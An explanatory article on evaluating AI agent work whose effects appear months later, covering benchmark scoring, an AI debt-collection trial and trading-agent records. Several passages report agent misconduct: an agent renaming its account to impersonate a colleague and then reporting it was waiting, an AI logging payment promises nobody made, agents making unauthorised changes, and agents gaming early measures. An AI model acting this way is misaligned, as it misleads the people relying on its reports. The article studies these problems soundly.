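# Evaluating delegated agent work whose consequences only appear months later

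## Why finished work is hard to judge before its consequences arrive

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening a file, running a search or sending a message, and carries them out through software tools. People and organisations now give agents whole tasks as well as single questions. Evaluating the work means finding out whether it helped the person who asked for it, and for many tasks nobody can know that on the day the agent finishes. For example, a borrower takes years to repay a loan, and it takes months to learn whether a new employee is working out. Medical researchers faced this problem long before computer scientists did, and they still argue over surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements used in place of the outcomes patients care about.

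Delegated work is a task that a person or organisation gives to an AI system, with limited checking along the way. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system as a language model plus a "harness", the surrounding software that feeds the model information and executes its actions on files, applications and records. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) adds that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a job.

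The late outcome is the result the delegator cares about, when that result can be seen only weeks, months or years after the agent has finished. An early measure is anything that can be seen when the agent finishes or soon after, such as a passed test, a customer's rating or a debtor's promise to pay.

### How benchmarks score an agent

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task as a desired end state together with a "checkable completion criterion". In the programming benchmark SWE-bench, for example, the agent receives a real bug report and the relevant code, and a program then tests the repaired code. For a messaging task in AndroidWorld, which tests agents on phones, the checker examines the phone's message database for the right number and the right text. WorkBench, a set of office tasks, compares five databases with their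 expected contents after the agent finishes.

The checker returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) notes that most public leaderboards still rank agents by a single score of this kind.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an average success rate treats a harmless formatting slip and a deleted file alike. It also hides whether an agent gets the same result each time it tries a task. Suppose one agent always solves the same 50 tasks out of 100 and always fails the rest, while another has an even chance on every task. Both average 50%. To distinguish them, the researchers run each task several times, take the share p of successful runs, and compute (2p − 1)² for each task. The consistent agent gets 1 and the erratic one gets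 0. They applied twelve reliability measures to 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) raises a different concern, that an agent can pass a task while making changes the user had not authorised. Several models completed most of the work in its simulated office tasks but differed sharply in how often they made such changes.

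These measures improve on the plain average, but an evaluator can compute all of them as soon as the runs end. When human experts replace the checking program, they also judge the work at that point. In the Remote Labor Index, as Xu and colleagues describe it, evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the finished project, and they don't consider what the client thinks of it a year later.

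### A loan refinanced in twenty minutes

In an invented example, a bakery owes $300,000 at a fixed interest rate of 8%. The loan has three years left, and the bakery pays only interest until it ends, so the debt doesn't shrink. The owner asks an agent to find a cheaper loan. In twenty minutes the agent compares six offers and completes an application, and the bakery moves to a new loan at 6.5%, whose rate the lender may adjust once a year as market rates move. A checker confirms that the old debt is gone, the new rate is lower and the forms are complete, so the agent scores 1.

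The saving appears to be 1.5% of $300,000, which is $4,500 a year or $13,500 over the three years. But the agent never opened an annex to the old contract that sets a $9,000 fee for early repayment, and the former lender sends the bill a month later. Nobody knows where market rates will go, and the agent's score is 1 whether they stay the same or rise. If they stay the same, the bakery ends up $4,500 ahead after paying the fee. If the new rate rises to 9% after the first year, the bakery saves $4,500 in year one, pays $3,000 extra in each of the next two years, and ends up $10,500 behind after the fee.

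A stricter record of the run would not have shown how the bakery's loan would turn out. Xu and colleagues distinguish four stages: the agent attempts an action, the other system accepts the request, the change takes effect, and someone checks the effect against the requirements. The loan can pass through all four on the first afternoon, months before its consequences appear.

Leaving out later consequences can reverse a benchmark's ranking of agents. Suppose two agents refinance loans for many firms, and a loan counts as good only if it passes the checker and leaves the firm better off after three years. The first agent's loans pass 95% of the time, and 80% of those turn out well, so 76% of its loans are good. The second agent's loans pass 90% of the time, and 90% of those turn out well, so 81% are good. The benchmark measures only the pass rate, so it ranks the first agent higher.

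### Latent faults and open outcomes

The bakery has two kinds of problem. The repayment fee is a latent fault, an error already present when the agent delivers the work but noticed only later. The future interest rate creates an open outcome, a result that depends on events after delivery, so inspecting the work cannot settle it. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a competent reviewer with unlimited time and access to every document that exists today could find the problem. She would find the fee but not next year's interest rate.

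The remedy for latent faults is therefore more and better inspection, and one study offers some evidence of how much that could catch. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, using one instance of the language model Claude to read each run in full. The error behind the failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

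Wang and colleagues describe an odd example of such a fault. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code, using a simulated company's chat system. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Nobody restored the account name. In a real company, the change would stay in the user directory until someone noticed it. An agent that damages a document while editing it, without anyone noticing, leaves the same sort of fault.

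Wang and colleagues studied only runs that had already failed, so their percentages do not measure how many faults lie inside work that passed. A delegator would want that number, but it is harder to get because somebody has to look for faults in work that appears to be fine.

When the outcome is still open, a reviewer can usefully ask whether an adjustable rate was a sensible choice given the offers available that day. But sensible and reckless choices can each turn out well or badly, so even after three years, the fate of a single bakery is weak evidence of whether the agent chooses loans well. To judge that, an evaluator needs results from many bakeries.

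### Long tasks and long delays

Most of the large literature on "long-horizon" agents is about tasks that take many steps, not tasks whose consequences arrive late. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,547 papers on the subject, define a task's horizon as the number of decisions and actions needed to complete it. Debugging a large program is a long task in this sense because it may take hundreds of steps, but tests show whether the program works within minutes of the last step. Refinancing the bakery takes only a few steps, but its consequences take three years to appear.

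The best-known measurement in the field, the "time horizon" that the evaluation organisation METR publishes for leading models, is easily misread in the same way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours a human expert needs, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human working time for each task. The hours measure the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works or how long anyone waits for a result. METR also chose self-contained tasks that a program can score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Even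 a task that would take an expert a month can have an answer that someone can check as soon as the agent stops.

Xu and colleagues come closer with "work persistence", which concerns when an agent's responsibility ends. In their example, responsibility for a long run ends when the agent submits its result, while a duty to keep a service running may need only a short run each week but last for a quarter. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't cover the bakery case, where the agent's responsibility ended on the first afternoon and the consequences continued. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a delegated task, including its duration, how hard it is to verify and whether anyone can undo it. The list omits the time between completing a task and seeing its consequences. In their scheme, a successful verification closes the task and releases the payment.

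Some benchmarks shorten the wait by simulating the passage of time. E-Commerce Bench, for example, has an agent run a shop for a simulated year. But the programmers decided how the customers behave, so the final result is only as reliable as the simulation.

### Four difficulties

The most obvious difficulty is version turnover. Outcomes often take so long to appear that few people still use the agent that did the work. Between November 2025 and April 2026, METR added measurements for four successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to GPT-5.4. At that pace, a three-year loan arranged by any one of them would mature long after the model had been replaced.

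Another difficulty is attribution, which means deciding which of many intervening causes produced a result. If the bakery closes in its second year, the cause may be the loan or the supermarket that opened across the street. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a smaller version of this problem within a single run, where an early decision shows its effect only many turns later, though in that case a log records everything in between.

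Outcomes are often known only for the cases that a decision let through, a problem statisticians call selective labels. A bank that lends only to applicants an agent has approved will learn which of them repaid, but it will never learn whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

Finally, the agent can raise its score on an early measure without improving the later outcomes that the measure is meant to predict. If a company judges an agent by the ratings customers give right after a call, the agent can earn high ratings by promising refunds that the company will not pay. Tomašev and colleagues mention that an agent can also, more subtly, build a good reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

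### Comparing groups

The standard way to tell whether the agent's work caused a later outcome is random assignment, which medical researchers use to test drugs. If 400 firms wanted to refinance, a coin toss could decide whether the agent or a human broker arranged each loan. The firms that used a broker, as before, would be the control group. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on how well a firm is run or whether a supermarket is about to open next door, such factors would tend to balance out between the groups. If the groups later differed by more than chance could explain, the difference must have come from how the firms got their loans.

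The researchers next track all 400 firms for a set period, called the follow-up. Suppose that after two years 20 of the 200 firms with the agent have missed a payment, against 30 of the 200 in the control group. That is 10% against 15%, a difference of five percentage points in the agent's favour. Some of this difference may be luck, since another round of coin tosses would have produced different groups. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true difference about 95% of the time if the trial were repeated many times. Here the interval runs from roughly 1.5 points in the broker's favour to 11.5 points in the agent's, so the trial has not shown which of them does better. With 2,000 firms in each group and the same percentages, it would run from about 3 to 7 points in the agent's favour, leaving little doubt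 that the agent does better. Ten times as many firms make the interval about a third as wide, which is one reason good trials are expensive.

METR used the same approach in a pilot published in November 2026, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. Researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of working time to make the same piece of software run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the others had achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot needed no follow-up beyond the working day because a program's speed can be measured immediately.

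In the loan trial, the length of follow-up matters as much as the number of firms. If the researchers stopped after six months, most of the adjustable rates would not yet have changed, and they would count a firm heading for trouble in its second year as a success. Statisticians call this incomplete knowledge of outcomes censoring. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the researchers still have to wait for the payments to fall due.

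## Debt-collection calls made by AI

A Chinese consumer lender ran a trial much like the loan example, with real debts and a year of follow-up. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed the results in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*. The lender makes unsecured loans, mostly to people under 30 and mostly at 24% annual interest, the legal maximum. When a borrower misses a monthly payment, the company sends reminders on the first day and starts phoning on the second.

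Since 2018 some of the callers have been AI. The software recognises speech, sorts each reply into one of seven categories (the borrower agrees to pay, wants more time, denies having a debt and so on) and answers from a script. Its voice is recognisably synthetic. It asks for payment within two hours, and the average conversation lasts 28 seconds. Human callers follow looser templates and earn part of their salary from what they collect.

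To compare the two, the researchers added up everything a borrower paid towards the missed payment, including late fees. They discounted each payment to its value on day 2, using a rate of 24% a year, or about 0.066% a day, and divided the total by the amount overdue on day 2. A result of 0.80 means the lender has recovered 80% of the overdue amount, valued at day 2. A payment that arrives five days later is worth about 0.3% less, so over a year the measure mostly reflects whether the money arrives at all.

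### Two comparisons in one company

The first comparison relies on a company rule. If a borrower has 300 yuan (about $42) or less left to repay on the loan, the AI nearly always keeps the case permanently. Larger debts pass to human callers by day 6 at the latest. Borrowers who owe 299 yuan are much like those who owe 301, so a sudden jump in repayment at 300 yuan should come from the difference in callers. This method is called a regression discontinuity design. The researchers used about a million debts between 100 and 500 yuan to estimate average repayment just below and just above the line. Borrowers' age, education and credit scores did not jump at 300 yuan, and repayment did not jump at made-up thresholds of 200 and 400 yuan.

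This comparison is less clear in the first few days because humans did not handle all the cases just above the line until day 6. According to the paper's description of the design, the AI handled about 80% of them on days 2 and 3 and about 60% on days 4 and 5, though a later passage has the early shares the other way round.

The second comparison is a randomised trial covering 147,424 debts. Each month the company set aside a random 10% of the larger debts of borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time. Half of these borrowers got AI calls on days 2 to 5 and human calls from day 6, and the other half got human calls throughout.

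### The gap by date

The table shows how far the AI group trailed the human group in the share of the overdue amount recovered, and what an evaluator who stopped on that day might have concluded.

| Last day of follow-up | AI permanently (debts near 300 yuan) | AI on days 2–5, then humans (larger debts) | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | 5.0 points behind | 12.1 points behind | AI calls are costly, above all on larger debts |
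| Day 10 | 7.8 points behind | 2.3 points behind | Humans can repair most of the loss if they take over |
| Day 30 | 9.2 points behind | 0.8 points behind | AI alone keeps losing ground, while an AI start soon stops mattering |
| Day 360 | 4.6 points behind | 0.7 points behind | AI alone makes up half its lost ground, but the small loss from an AI start lasts |

If the company had stopped measuring on day 5, it would have overestimated the AI's shortfall in the randomised trial and underestimated it in the other comparison. In the trial, the AI's results looked very poor on day 5, but most of the missing money was only late, and human callers collected it within days. In the other comparison, the AI's deficit nearly doubled between day 5 and day 30. It then shrank, probably because the AI kept phoning almost twice a day all year while the humans called less often.

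The measurement date also changes which borrowers a company would leave to the AI. Under permanent AI assignment, the gap was at first wider for borrowers with good credit scores. These borrowers mostly caught up, to within about two points, while the gap for those with poor scores kept growing for a month. A company relying on the first days' figures would therefore have given the AI the borrowers with poor scores, the group that ended with the largest gap.

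The 0.7-point difference remaining at the end of the randomised trial is small but unlikely to be due to chance, as the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.35 to 1 point. A trial with 2,000 borrowers in each group, the larger size in the loan example, would have had a margin of error of about two points either way and could easily have missed the difference.

### What a promise to pay is worth

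Debt collectors usually judge a call by whether the debtor promises to pay, rather than waiting a year for the outcome, because people generally dislike breaking a promise. At one company, a human caller who gets a promise keeps the case for another day and receives credit if the money arrives in time.

Choi and colleagues looked at the first call each borrower in the randomised trial answered on day 2. Of those who spoke to the AI, 44% promised to pay, against 65% of those who spoke to a human. Borrowers who made a promise to the AI were also less likely to pay anything that same day: 34% did, against 54% of those who had promised a human.

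Suppose the company had just introduced the AI and knew only how promises to human callers turn out. After a human call, 54% of borrowers who promise pay the same day, and so do 28% of those who don't. Applying those rates to the AI's calls gives

0.44 × 0.54 + 0.56 × 0.28 ≈ 0.39.

The company would expect 39% of the AI's borrowers to pay that day, not far below the 45% who paid after a human call, but only 27% did. The forecast ranks the two callers correctly but predicts less than a third of the gap between them, because it assumes that a promise is equally likely to be kept whoever obtains it. Medical statisticians' formal conditions for replacing a late measure with an early one rely on much the same assumption. Combining promises with other early measures into a surrogate index, a single prediction of the late outcome, would not help if all the data behind it came from human calls.

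Some of the difference could come from record-keeping. Human callers may log a promise to pay by the end of the next day, while the AI logs only promises to pay the same day. That should make same-day payment less common after a promise to a human, yet it was more common. The AI also logged some promises that nobody made. A research assistant found no promise in 16 of 100 transcripts where the AI had logged one. If those 16 borrowers paid as often as people who made no promise, about 37% of the real promises to the AI led to payment that day, still far below the 54% for promises to human callers.

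The researchers suggest that people feel less obligation to a machine. That is plausible, but borrowers who make promises to an AI may be different people from those who make them to a human. The AI was also slower to follow up. When it called again on the day of a promise, it waited more than three and a half hours on average, while human callers typically waited about an hour and a half. The researchers estimate from differences among the human callers that this delay could explain about 1.4 points of the 8.8-point gap in collections on day 2.

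An even earlier measurement would not have shown the problem at all. Fifteen minutes after the call, 4.8% of borrowers called by the AI had paid something, compared with 4.5% of those called by humans. The AI fell behind over the following hours.

### Upgrades that improved the early numbers

The company upgraded its AI caller five times during the study. At each upgrade, it randomly assigned cases to the old or new version, so the versions can be compared fairly. From the first version, V1, to the fourth, V4, the share of borrowers who promised to pay rose by 11 points, and the amount recovered by day 5 rose by 3 points.

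The early gain, which an engineering team would reasonably have called a success, had disappeared by day 10. The AI had collected the easier money, so the human callers who took over on day 6 found less to collect. At 180 and 360 days, V1 and V4 did not differ significantly in money recovered, and V4's borrowers were no less likely to miss later payments.

The two early measures diverged after the next upgrade. V5 obtained 8 to 11 points fewer promises than V4, depending on whether one adjusts for the time of day, but the money recovered did not drop significantly. A company that chose between versions by counting promises would have kept V4, even though it did not recover significantly more money.

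Newer versions replaced the agent here too. When the debts that V1 handled in April 2021 reached the one-year mark, the company was already using V5.

### Missed payments in the following year

The figures so far concern only the payment that the borrower had originally missed. Choi and colleagues also checked the next twelve monthly payments on the same loans. Of the borrowers whose calls began with AI, 62.7% were late with the next payment, compared with 60.4% in the human group. The gap stayed between 1 and 2.5 percentage points all year and was 1.3 points for the twelfth payment. Added together, the twelve gaps come to roughly 20 extra late payments for every 100 borrowers with a full year left to pay, which an evaluator tracking only the original debt would not have seen.

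Choi and colleagues conclude that AI calls do lasting damage to the company's relationship with its borrowers. As evidence that this damage is specific to AI, they show that less effective human calls had no lasting effect. Borrowers whose first call came at a weekend paid 1.5 points less on that day, and those assigned to a less experienced caller paid about one point less, but both differences soon disappeared. The researchers admit that this test is only suggestive, because even the weaker human callers were much more effective than the AI, and a human as ineffective as the AI might have done the same harm.

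Borrowers who fell behind again usually got the same kind of first caller as before, so many people in the AI group heard from the AI repeatedly during the year. The later gaps may therefore reflect several rounds of AI calls. Repeated calls cannot explain the gap in the next payment, which was the largest of the twelve.

The trial also had no group that received no calls, so it cannot separate harm done by the AI from the loss of a benefit that only human callers provide. Many borrowers in the AI group paid by day 5 and never spoke to a human about that debt. Laudenbach and Siegel found in *Personal Communication in an Automated World* that late borrowers who spoke with a bank's human agent were less likely to fall behind again than those who didn't. If a human conversation has that effect, replacing it with an AI call would raise later delinquency even if the AI call itself did no harm.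 The lender's loss is the same either way, but the remedy may differ, because a brief human call after payment might restore a missing benefit but do less for a borrower the AI had put off.

The later payments matter even more because the AI is so cheap. After the researchers subtracted callers' salaries, the one-year gap in the randomised trial was no longer statistically significant when every debt counted equally, but the AI group was still 0.4 points behind when larger debts counted for more. A lender might well choose the AI based on those numbers, especially since they exclude the cost of recruiting and managing more than 2,000 human callers. But they also exclude the cost of developing the software and any loss from the extra late payments.

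### Newer callers

All the evidence in this study comes from one lender with young, risky customers, and the six versions of the AI date from 2021 and 2022, before companies began to build callers on large language models. Symend, which sells AI collection software, makes this objection about the AI in *How Two-Way AI Conversations Are Replacing One-Way Collection Notices* (2026). It accepts the finding but blames the fixed script, and argues that an AI that adapts to each borrower's situation would do better. That may be right, but Symend offers no repayment results for its own system. It also reports the drop in promises as 21%, but a fall from 65% to 44% is 21 percentage points, or about a third.

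A better script would not help much if borrowers hold back because they know they are talking to a machine. Choi and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Xueming Luo and others, in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient humans did. When the AI disclosed at the start that it was an AI, its success rate fell by about 80%. Newer AI voices may be hard to tell from human ones, but Symend notes that a growing number of US states require AI callers to identify themselves.

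Companies using the newer callers mostly publish totals. Cline (2026), in *AI debt collector rakes in R10m per month*, reports that a caller named Zoey, built by the South African firm Nutun, made more than 1.8 million calls in one month and collected almost 7 million rand. That is about 4 rand a call, a figure that can't be judged without knowing what similar borrowers would have paid after human calls or no calls. The software company Parloa advertises 29.4% more "payment commitments" on its *Debt collection* page, but the same measure would have made the Chinese lender's AI look better than it was.

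Collection totals can even count a mistake as a success. Futurism describes an AI agent that phoned a man in Seattle about a $266 dispute with a former landlord, which he had already settled, and asked whether he would like to pay by card or bank transfer. If he had paid again, the collector's figures for that day would have looked better.

Some developers instead test whether the caller follows the law. Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, trained a Thai voice agent on 2,506 conversations covering 297 randomly varied procedures, then tested it on four procedures it had not seen. One rule in debt collection is that the agent must confirm it has reached the debtor before mentioning the debt. Breaking that rule is a latent fault, which a reviewer can find in the recording without waiting. Whether a lawful call leads to repayment is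 an open outcome.

Newer experiments on related tasks are more favourable to AI. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, randomly assigned visitors to 20 shopping, travel and service websites to chat with either an AI sales agent or the site's staff. Among visitors who used the chat, 11.26% of those assigned to the AI went on to buy, book or enquire, compared with 11.20% of those assigned to staff. Tannenbaum works for the company that makes the agent, and the study deducted refunds and cancellations only until 30 days after the trial ended. Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, found that AI voice agents did better than human recruiters at interviewing job applicants, though interviewers ask much less of applicants than collectors ask of debtors.

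Asking for a donation is closer to debt collection, because the person has to give up money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI drew more real donations than professional canvassers did in text conversations. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new decision about donating and detected no remaining effect of either. The estimated difference was 1.4 points in the AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 points in the canvassers' favour to 5 points in the AI's. That interval includes a lasting AI disadvantage as large as the one- to two-point gaps at the Chinese lender.

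## Trading agents judged over weeks

The Chinese lender waited a year to learn what its AI calls had cost, but a trading agent, in which a language model decides what to buy and sell, produces a result every day, because anyone can value its portfolio when the market closes. However, the investor wants to know whether the agent picks investments well enough to keep beating a cheap index fund. A few weeks of gains or losses are mostly luck, because prices swing so much for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices.

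### Why skill takes years to show

An agent's return is the percentage by which its portfolio grows or shrinks. A reckless agent can earn a high return for a while, so investors usually compare the return with the risk. The Sharpe ratio is the average return minus what safe government bills pay, divided by the standard deviation of the returns, which measures how far they typically stray from their average. If an agent averages 9% a year with a standard deviation of 10 points, and bills pay 4%, its Sharpe ratio is (9 − 4)/10 = 0.5. That is respectable, though lower than the 0.64 that R/Finance's *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio*, a conference presentation, gives for the stock market as a whole.

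An evaluator can only estimate the Sharpe ratio from the returns that happened to occur. *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (Lo, 2002) gives the standard error of that estimate. In the simplest case, with n independent returns, it is about √((1 + S²/2)/n), where S is the ratio for a single period. An annual ratio of 0.5 is only about 0.03 per day, so with daily returns the S² term hardly matters and the error is close to 1/√n. Converting a daily ratio to an annual one multiplies both the ratio and its error by √252, because a year has about 252 trading days. The error of the annual ratio is therefore about √(252/n), or one divided by the square root of the number of years.

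The table counts a ratio as standing out if it is at least twice its standard error.

| Length of record | Standard error of the annual ratio | True ratio needed to stand out |
|---|---|---|
| 50 trading days | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 years | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 16 years | 0.25 | 0.5 |

An agent with a true ratio of 0.5 has only an even chance of passing this test after 16 years. For an 80% chance, it needs a record of about 31 years. After 50 trading days, an agent whose true ratio is zero has about a one in three chance of showing a ratio above 1. QWAFAFEW (2017), a society of investment analysts, points out that the error is even larger for strategies with occasional heavy losses. For example, an agent that in effect sells insurance against crashes can look excellent until a crash comes.

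Valuing the portfolio every hour would not help measure its average growth, which depends only on the starting value, the final value and the time between them.

Adding more agents doesn't help much either. In the debt trial, adding borrowers narrowed the confidence interval because their payments were largely independent of each other, but the returns of agents that trade the same market on the same days tend to rise and fall together. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded their users' real cryptocurrency for 21 days and called their language model 7.5 million times. That is a very large record of how agents behave, but it covers only three weeks of one market.

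### Market gains mistaken for skill

Much of a portfolio's return comes from how strongly it moves with the market. This exposure is usually measured by beta. A portfolio with a beta of 0.5 tends to gain or lose half a percent when the market gains or loses one percent. Alpha is the return that remains after subtracting what the exposure would have earned. Suppose Treasury bills pay 4%, the market returns 12% and an agent has a beta of 0.5. Exposure accounts for 4 + 0.5 × (12 − 4) = 8%. If the agent earned 9%, its alpha is 1%. If it earned 8%, its alpha is zero, and its owner could have had the same result by putting half the money in an index fund and half in bills.

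Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, ran several agents in live markets for two months. They highlight one whose Sharpe ratio on Tesla shares was 6.47, and say that it outperformed buying and holding the shares. Buying and holding had a ratio of 6.00 but earned more, 46.9% against the agent's 40.8%. Tesla's share price had risen sharply, so an agent could get a high ratio just by owning the shares most of the time. Two months is too short to distinguish a ratio of 6.47 from one of 6.00, and 6.47 was also the best result from several language models. The same agent running on Gemini 2.0 Flash had a ratio of 1.60.

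### Fifty days, 21 models

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 language models over 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each model divided a simulated portfolio among 15 large US stocks and cash, using live prices and news. All 21 made money, with returns from 1.78% to 6.25% and Sharpe ratios from 0.60 to 2.64.

The error in each ratio is about 2.2, but comparisons between the models are more precise because they chose among the same few stocks and so shared much of their luck. If no model was better than another and their daily returns had a correlation of 0.9, luck alone would produce an expected gap of about 2.7 between the best and worst of 21 ratios. At a correlation of 0.95, the expected gap would be about 1.9. The actual gap was 2.04, so the stock results give little reason to think that any model traded better than the rest.

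Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.054) between the models' stock returns and their scores on LMArena, a leaderboard of general chatbot quality. They conclude that general ability does not carry over to trading. They may be right, but if returns are mostly luck, they would correlate only weakly with LMArena scores even if better models do trade better. Luck could also explain their finding that success with stocks did not predict success on Polymarket, an event-betting site where 17 of the 21 models lost money.

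The researchers checked whether the agents were guessing at random by recalculating returns as if each agent had held its portfolio from several days earlier. On Polymarket, the older portfolios did about 2% worse. With stocks, a two-day delay slightly improved returns, which is weak support for the idea that the agents were reacting usefully to the news.

### Replaying past markets

A replay, which traders call a backtest, runs the agent through old prices and news as if they were new. It can cover years of trading in a few hours, and researchers can repeat it with every new model. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, built one from the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of January to November 2026. After every fifth trading day, the agent saw prices and headlines for 56 large US companies and placed orders. The replay filled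 them at the next morning's opening price and charged trading costs.

In 91 runs of six models, no alpha was statistically significant. By itself this is weak evidence against skill, because the alpha from a single run had a standard error of about 7.2 points a year, so only an alpha of about 14% would have been significant. With that much noise, it would take about 50 years to detect a true alpha of 2%. The average alpha over all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. In the median run, 78% of the return came from exposure to the market and to investment styles, such as a preference for growth companies or recent winners.

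Wang also got more information from a short period by scoring individual trades. For each of 9,101 purchases and sales, the program swapped the stock for a random one from the same sector on the same day. An agent without skill should on average rank at the 50th percentile of such random choices, and these agents ranked at the 54th.

In 2022 all six models kept more than half their money out of stocks and so lost less than the market's 18.6%, which might have impressed an investor. The same caution hurt them in 2020. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at its lowest point, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

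Two runs of the same model ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average when they differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the program's random choices. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. Reruns with the same seed differed by about as much, 5.4 points, partly because a language model's answers vary from one run to the next. Averaging several runs removes much of this variation, but it doesn't remove the effect of market luck, because every run trades the same days.

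### How the future leaks into a replay

A replay is fair only if the agent knows nothing that happened later, which is hard to arrange. Wang tested a simple rule of buying a stock for a day after a headline reports good earnings or a better outlook, and betting against it after bad news. The rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade when headlines were matched to prices by calendar date, but lost 6.7 when they were matched by the minute of publication and trades were made at the next opening.

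The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed. A headline from 16:05 has the same date as the 16:00 closing price, so the first version of the rule bought at 16:00 on news that came out five minutes later. Wang also let the agents see evening headlines early but still filled their orders the next morning. The agents earned no more than before, so the false profit depends on trading at a price that predates the news.

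The second leak is the model's memory. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without showing it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25 and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Remembering the past did not always produce a profit. In the replay, showing GPT-5.6 Luna the companies' real names did not improve its forecasts. But the names did matter in a second paper by Wang, *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), in which agents traded before earnings announcements. A Gemini-based agent that saw the names earned 32.6 basis points per announcement before its training cutoff and lost 25.5 after it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study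 in which trading agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51 to 62% after the cutoff. Some of that drop could reflect a change in the market, not just the model's lack of memory of the later period.

The choice of stocks can also leak information about the future. Wang's 56 companies are among the largest today, so in 2020 the list favoured firms that would go on to do well. Holding all of them in equal amounts would have returned 40.1% that year, against 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500.

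Because of these leaks, testing on older data doesn't easily solve the problem of short records. The FINSABER benchmark, as Wang describes it, tests strategies over two decades and more than 100 securities. Twenty years would reduce the error of a Sharpe ratio to about 0.22, which is low enough to recognise a good investor. But today's models were trained on text about most of those years. Hiding names and dates helps, though a model may still recognise a famous crash from the pattern of prices.

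Published studies rarely give enough detail to rule such problems out. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 of them. None fully documented when information became available, what the model might remember, how the researchers chose the assets, what trading cost, or how they picked the version of the agent they reported. One team chose its agent's risk setting based on which setting earned the most during the test. Of ten studies with real prices and complete dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year. The reviewers selected the studies by hand. They judged only what each study reported, so some teams may have taken precautions they didn't mention, but readers still can't rely on the profits in these papers.

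### What live arenas can settle

In live arenas, models trade as the news arrives, so they can't already know the outcomes. By contrast, as ThinkAdvisor (2026) points out, a current model that replays March 2020 has already learned how that month turned out. The drawback of live arenas is that a model released next year can't trade live on the days used to score this year's models, and by the time a model has a long record, its users will probably have moved on to a newer one.

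Most arenas are short, perhaps because the models mostly lose money, as ThinkAdvisor suggests. The first season of Alpha Arena, a cryptocurrency contest, lasted just over two weeks, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. Each of the six models started with $10,000. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Qwen3 Max finished first with $12,231 and GPT-5 last with $4,126. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio estimated over such a short period is about 5, so the ranking is almost no evidence of which model trades better.

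Evaluators can still learn a lot about risk from a short test. Fifty daily returns are enough to estimate a portfolio's standard deviation to within about 10%, and two weeks were enough to show that GPT-5, which lost 59% of its money in that time, was making very large bets. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* found that, over six weeks of live trading, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 borrowed heavily while GPT-5.4 stayed cautious.

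An owner can also check within weeks whether an agent follows instructions and stays within its limits. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its money in cash in uncertain or dangerous markets, the share it held in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 30 percentage points.

### Stronger models

Wang tested only small and mid-size models, so a more capable one might do better. In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in live markets for 30 days in spring 2026. In the version with a large set of software tools, pairs of models swapped places in the ranking by return 21 times, while the ranking by how well they used the tools never changed. A stable tool-use score is useful for choosing a trader only if it predicts profit. In this version, Grok 4.20 earned the most with the lowest tool-use score,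 but 30 days is too short to tell whether that was luck.

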